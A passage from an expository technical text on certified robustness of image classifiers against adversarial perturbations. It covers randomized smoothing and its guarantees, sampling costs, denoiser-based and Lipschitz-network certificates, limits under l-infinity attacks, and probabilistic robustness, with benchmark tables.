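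From this gap, More and colleagues recover a lower bound on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as Wu and colleagues'. When they consider only functions with small loss, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and on how small the loss is. Neither version depends on the number of parameters, because both cover all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. It is still unknown whether a model with far fewer than $nd$ parameters must do badly on attacked test images.

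## Guarantees from adding random noise to the input

Training can produce a smooth classifier, but so can averaging any classifier's answers over random noise added to the input, whatever the classifier's size or weights. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact guarantee that this averaging gives when the noise is Gaussian. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee.

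The method starts from a base classifier $f$. It adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, runs $f$ on many such noisy copies, and answers with the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\sigma Z)=c\big),$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. Here $g$ is the smoothed classifier. Suppose that at $x$ the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same label at every point closer to $x$ than

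$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This is a worst-case guarantee, or certificate, for the input $x$. It holds for every $f$ and every perturbation shorter than $R$, even if the attacker knows $f$ and $\sigma$. With two labels, $p_B=1-p_A$, so the formula becomes $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

### Why the vote changes slowly

Let $h$ be 1 where $f$ gives a particular label and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat h(x)=\mathbb{E}\,h(x+\sigma Z)$ be that label's share of the vote. Although $h$ jumps at the decision boundary, $\hat h$ is smooth. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives its slope in the direction of a unit vector $u$:

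$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\sigma Z)\,(u\cdot Z)\big].$$

If the vote share is $p$, this slope is largest when $h$ equals 1 exactly on the fraction $p$ of draws with the largest values of $u\cdot Z$, which fill a half-space. Since $u\cdot Z$ is a standard normal variable, the expectation in that case is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so the two factors cancel in the chain rule. The function $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ therefore has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$.

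A perturbation $\delta$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount, so the runner-up class stays less probable than the top class as long as $\|\delta\| < R$.

The slope of the vote share itself is at most $0.4/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the vote share changes by at most 0.8 per unit of distance, even if the only known Lipschitz bound for the base network is 59,049, as in the example of ten matrices.

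Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The worst base classifier is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Smoothing leaves a two-label linear classifier unchanged, and its certified radius equals the distance from the input to the boundary.

### Shifting the errors and expanding them

Half-spaces are also the extreme case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, but there they set a lower limit. Let $E$ be the set of points to which $f$ gives a wrong label for the image $x$, let $\mu$ be the distribution of the noisy copies, and let $p=\mu(E)$. For any perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$,

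$$P(x+\delta+\sigma Z\in E)\;\le\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac r\sigma\Big)\;\le\;\mu(E_r).$$

The left side is the base classifier's error rate when the attacker moves the image and the defender then adds noise. The right side is the share of noisy copies that an attacker could turn into errors by moving each copy after seeing its noise. Among sets of equal probability, half-spaces gain the most probability from a shift and the least from an expansion.

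If $f$ errs on 1% of noisy copies and $r=2.33\sigma$, the middle term is one half. An attacker who must choose a perturbation smaller than $r$ before the noise is drawn cannot overturn the majority vote. But an attacker who sees the noise first can make $f$ err on at least half of the copies, using perturbations of size up to $r$. The defender therefore has to draw fresh noise for each query. If the defender reused a known set of noise vectors, the vote would be a fixed function of the input, and the attacker could search for inputs where it is wrong.

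The example of the thin parallel sheets shows how much the base and smoothed classifiers can differ in robustness. The base function changes its value only at the sheets, and every point lies within 0.5 of one. With $\sigma=0.5$, about one noisy copy in a million lands in a sheet. The vote among the copies therefore certifies the smoothed classifier to a radius of about 2.4, nearly five times the distance within which an attack on the base function is certain to exist.

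This is consistent with Sutton and colleagues' finding that random noise does not reveal nearby attacks. Sampling still gives no lower bound on the distance from $x$ to the base model's nearest error, but it does measure the vote share, which is all the smoothed classifier's certificate needs. A defender who computes the certificate but then answers with a single run of $f$ on the clean input loses the guarantee.

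### The number of samples

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from $n$ noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose that all $n$ copies receive the same label. If that label's true probability were below $\alpha^{1/n}$, such a unanimous result would have probability below $\alpha$. With failure probability $\alpha$, the certified radius is therefore

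$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.001$ and 100,000 samples, the bound on $p_A$ is 0.999931 and the radius is 1.91. More samples add little:

| Samples, all in agreement | Certified radius at $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1 million | 2.17 |
| 1 billion | 2.84 |

Doubling the radius of 1.91 would take more than 500 trillion samples. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label, although its true radius is infinite. In practice, a much larger radius requires more noise.

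The failure probability of 0.001 comes only from the defender's random sampling. It holds for any input, including one an attacker chose, because the defender draws the noise after the input is fixed.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 samples, using a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. Their procedure abstains if the vote is too close to call with confidence. At $\sigma=0.25$ it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more frequent by moving an image almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that the majority class won't change within that radius, but it doesn't prevent these abstentions.

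### Accuracy under heavy noise

The noise is much longer than the attacks it protects against. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has length about 194, roughly a hundred times the radius of 1.91. The base classifier has to recognize images despite this noise, and a network trained only on clean images does so poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

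Later systems clean each noisy copy before classifying it, usually with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The certificate still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier $f$. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for such a system with fixed noise and for its own version, which chooses a noise level for each image. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each system classified correctly and certified to at least the stated $\ell_2$ radius.

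| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 (2019), best $\sigma$ for each radius | 67 | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoiser, $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser, $\sigma=1.0$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Denoiser, $\sigma$ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The value at radius 2.0 is zero because the denoising systems used 10,000 samples, which limits the certified radius to 1.60 at $\sigma=0.5$ even when every sample gets the same label.

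An attacker might try to change the system's chosen noise level. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate stays valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure that it is, they also smooth the choice of noise level and use the smaller of the two certified radii. On ImageNet, their system covers a wider range of radii than a fixed noise level of $\sigma=0.5$ but does slightly worse at every radius up to 1.5. Their reported improvements of 9% to 17% are relative to an earlier method that also varies the noise.

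A denoiser can misjudge the noise and return an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that causes the most damage this way and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified $\ell_2$ accuracy than any earlier method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

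### Certificates without sampling

A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant can be certified without sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks from layers with Lipschitz constant 1, using matrices that preserve the length of every vector. The product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network, so that is also at most 1, and the certificate has no failure probability. On ImageNet, their network with two billion parameters classified 41.0% of images correctly and certified 22.4% to radius 1. The best smoothing result in the table was 52.4% certified at that radius.

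The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues' best network, trained with additional synthetic images, reached 92.7% accuracy and correctly classified and certified 55.8% of images to radius 0.42. The fixed-noise system that Sun and colleagues tested reached 86.6% accuracy and certified 57.0% to radius 0.5.

Another way to save time is to predict the outcome of the vote. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by sampling would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network to estimate the vote share in one run. They measure how much it overestimates the share on a separate set of images, and subtract a safety margin from all later estimates. In their experiments, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling, and the method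 saved as much computation as its training had used after about 100,000 queries.

But the margin is guaranteed only for new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. An image that an attacker has already altered does not come from that distribution, and the attacker could look for one whose vote share the second network overestimates. Sampling is slower, but its guarantee applies to each input, including altered images.

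*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger improvement for $\ell_1$ attacks on CIFAR-10. At radius 3, its certified accuracy is 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. The usual proof does not cover this calculation, because the linear approximation's vote share can differ from the network's. The figures are worst-case guarantees only if the method also bounds this difference.

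### Attacks on every pixel

Gaussian smoothing is well suited to $\ell_2$ attacks. Based on the vote shares alone, the set of perturbations it can certify is exactly a ball of radius $R$. An attacker who changes each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ moves the input by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the certificate covers such changes only up to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

For $R=1.91$, this is 0.034 on CIFAR-10. On a 224 by 224 colour image it is 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Certifying the usual 8/255 on the larger image requires $R=12.2$. With 100,000 samples, that takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

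The same limit applies to other kinds of noise. Suppose the noise is independent across pixels with standard deviation $s$, and the base classifier uses only the average pixel value. Averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to $s/\sqrt d$. If the input's average is a few times $s/\sqrt d$ from the classifier's threshold, nearly all noisy copies get the same label. But adding $\varepsilon$ to every pixel moves the average by $\varepsilon$, so a change of a few times $s/\sqrt d$ per pixel can overturn the vote. A certificate based only on vote shares must also be valid for this classifier, so it cannot guarantee robustness to changes of that size.

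In 2020, Greg Yang, Avrim Blum and Aounon Kumar, each with colleagues, proved general versions of this limit. Blum and colleagues showed that noise from any distribution must have a standard deviation of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in almost every pixel to certify an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ for all base classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works with any classifier because its certificate depends only on the vote share. This dependence also causes the limit, and a certificate that uses more information about the base model might avoid it.

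The radius doesn't have to shrink when the extra pixels only show the same scene at a higher resolution. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224-pixel image gives a 56-pixel image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Both $R$ and $\sqrt d$ then grow fourfold, so the certified change per pixel stays the same. This works only if the label doesn't depend on fine detail.

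On CIFAR-10, certifying robustness to changes of 8/255 this way requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. The best certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues report at radius 1.75 in their main comparison is 8.8%. The top RobustBench entry classified 73.71% of images correctly under actual attacks of size 8/255.

### Tolerating a small share of failures

Some researchers ask for less than protection against every perturbation. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count a classifier as robust at $x$ if it gives the wrong label on at most a share $\rho$ of random perturbations:

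$$P_\delta\big(f(x+\delta)\ne y\big)\le\rho,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ comes from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a ball. This property is called probabilistic robustness.

An example with two Gaussian clusters shows why probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little in high dimensions. An adversarially robust linear classifier must allow for the clusters moving towards each other by the full attack length $\varepsilon$. A probabilistically robust one need only allow for a distance $v_\rho$, chosen so that a share $\rho$ of the ball of perturbations lies beyond it in any one direction. Most of the ball's volume lies near its middle slice, so $v_\rho$ is only about 4% of $\varepsilon$ for $\rho=1\%$ in 3,072 dimensions. The loss of accuracy compared with the best ordinary classifier shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows for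 any fixed $\rho>0$, but not for $\rho=0$.

Robey and colleagues train networks for this property by drawing random perturbations of each image and minimizing the average loss over the most damaging fraction $\rho$ of them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of test images, with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255.

| Training | Correct without perturbation | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under PGD |
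|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |

Probabilistic training has the best result under random perturbations and the worst under attack. Its lead under random perturbations comes from its higher ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under random perturbations is about 94% of ordinary accuracy for probabilistic training and 98% for adversarial training. Adversarial training also did better in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which counts only images classified correctly without noise. Which method looks more robust to noise therefore depends on whether the score includes mistakes made without noise.

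### What a failure rate under noise bounds

Testing a model on an input with random noise added estimates how often the model fails on that input under that noise. If $n$ independent draws produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A hundred draws without a failure therefore establish a rate below about 3%, not below 1%.

The result extends to some other distributions. If another kind of noise makes every perturbation at most ten times as likely as the tested noise does, the failure rate is at most ten times as high. For Gaussian noise, the inequality behind smoothing also bounds the failure rate under noise around a shifted input. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a failure rate of one in 100,000 around the original image, moving the image by a distance of 1 raises the rate to at most 1.2%. The model may still fail on the shifted image itself, because a single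 point has probability zero under the noise.

Small noise gives almost no protection even after smoothing. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel value. If the noise were Gaussian with that standard deviation and the model were right on 99% of noisy copies, the certificate would extend to a distance of 0.042. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image about 41 times as far.

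Averaging over a whole test set hides further failures. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to all numerical inputs in a test set, compute the model's mean squared error, and repeat this to find a level that the error stays below with 95% probability. They plot this level against the amount of noise to show how quickly performance degrades. But if the model nearly always failed on one image in a thousand, the curve would hardly change.

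Probabilistic robustness is an appropriate requirement for sensor noise, which does not depend on the model. The test noise has to resemble the real noise, and the tolerated failure rate has to suit the number of noisy inputs the model will process. If a camera takes 30 frames per second with independent noise, a failure rate of 1% means a failure about every three seconds. A rate of one in 10,000 means one about every five and a half minutes.

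The requirement is too weak against an attacker. Someone who can compute gradients can find the perturbations that the tolerance excludes, as the 0.71% accuracy under PGD shows. If 1% of perturbations cause an error and the system allows repeated tries, even an attacker who guesses at random has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts.
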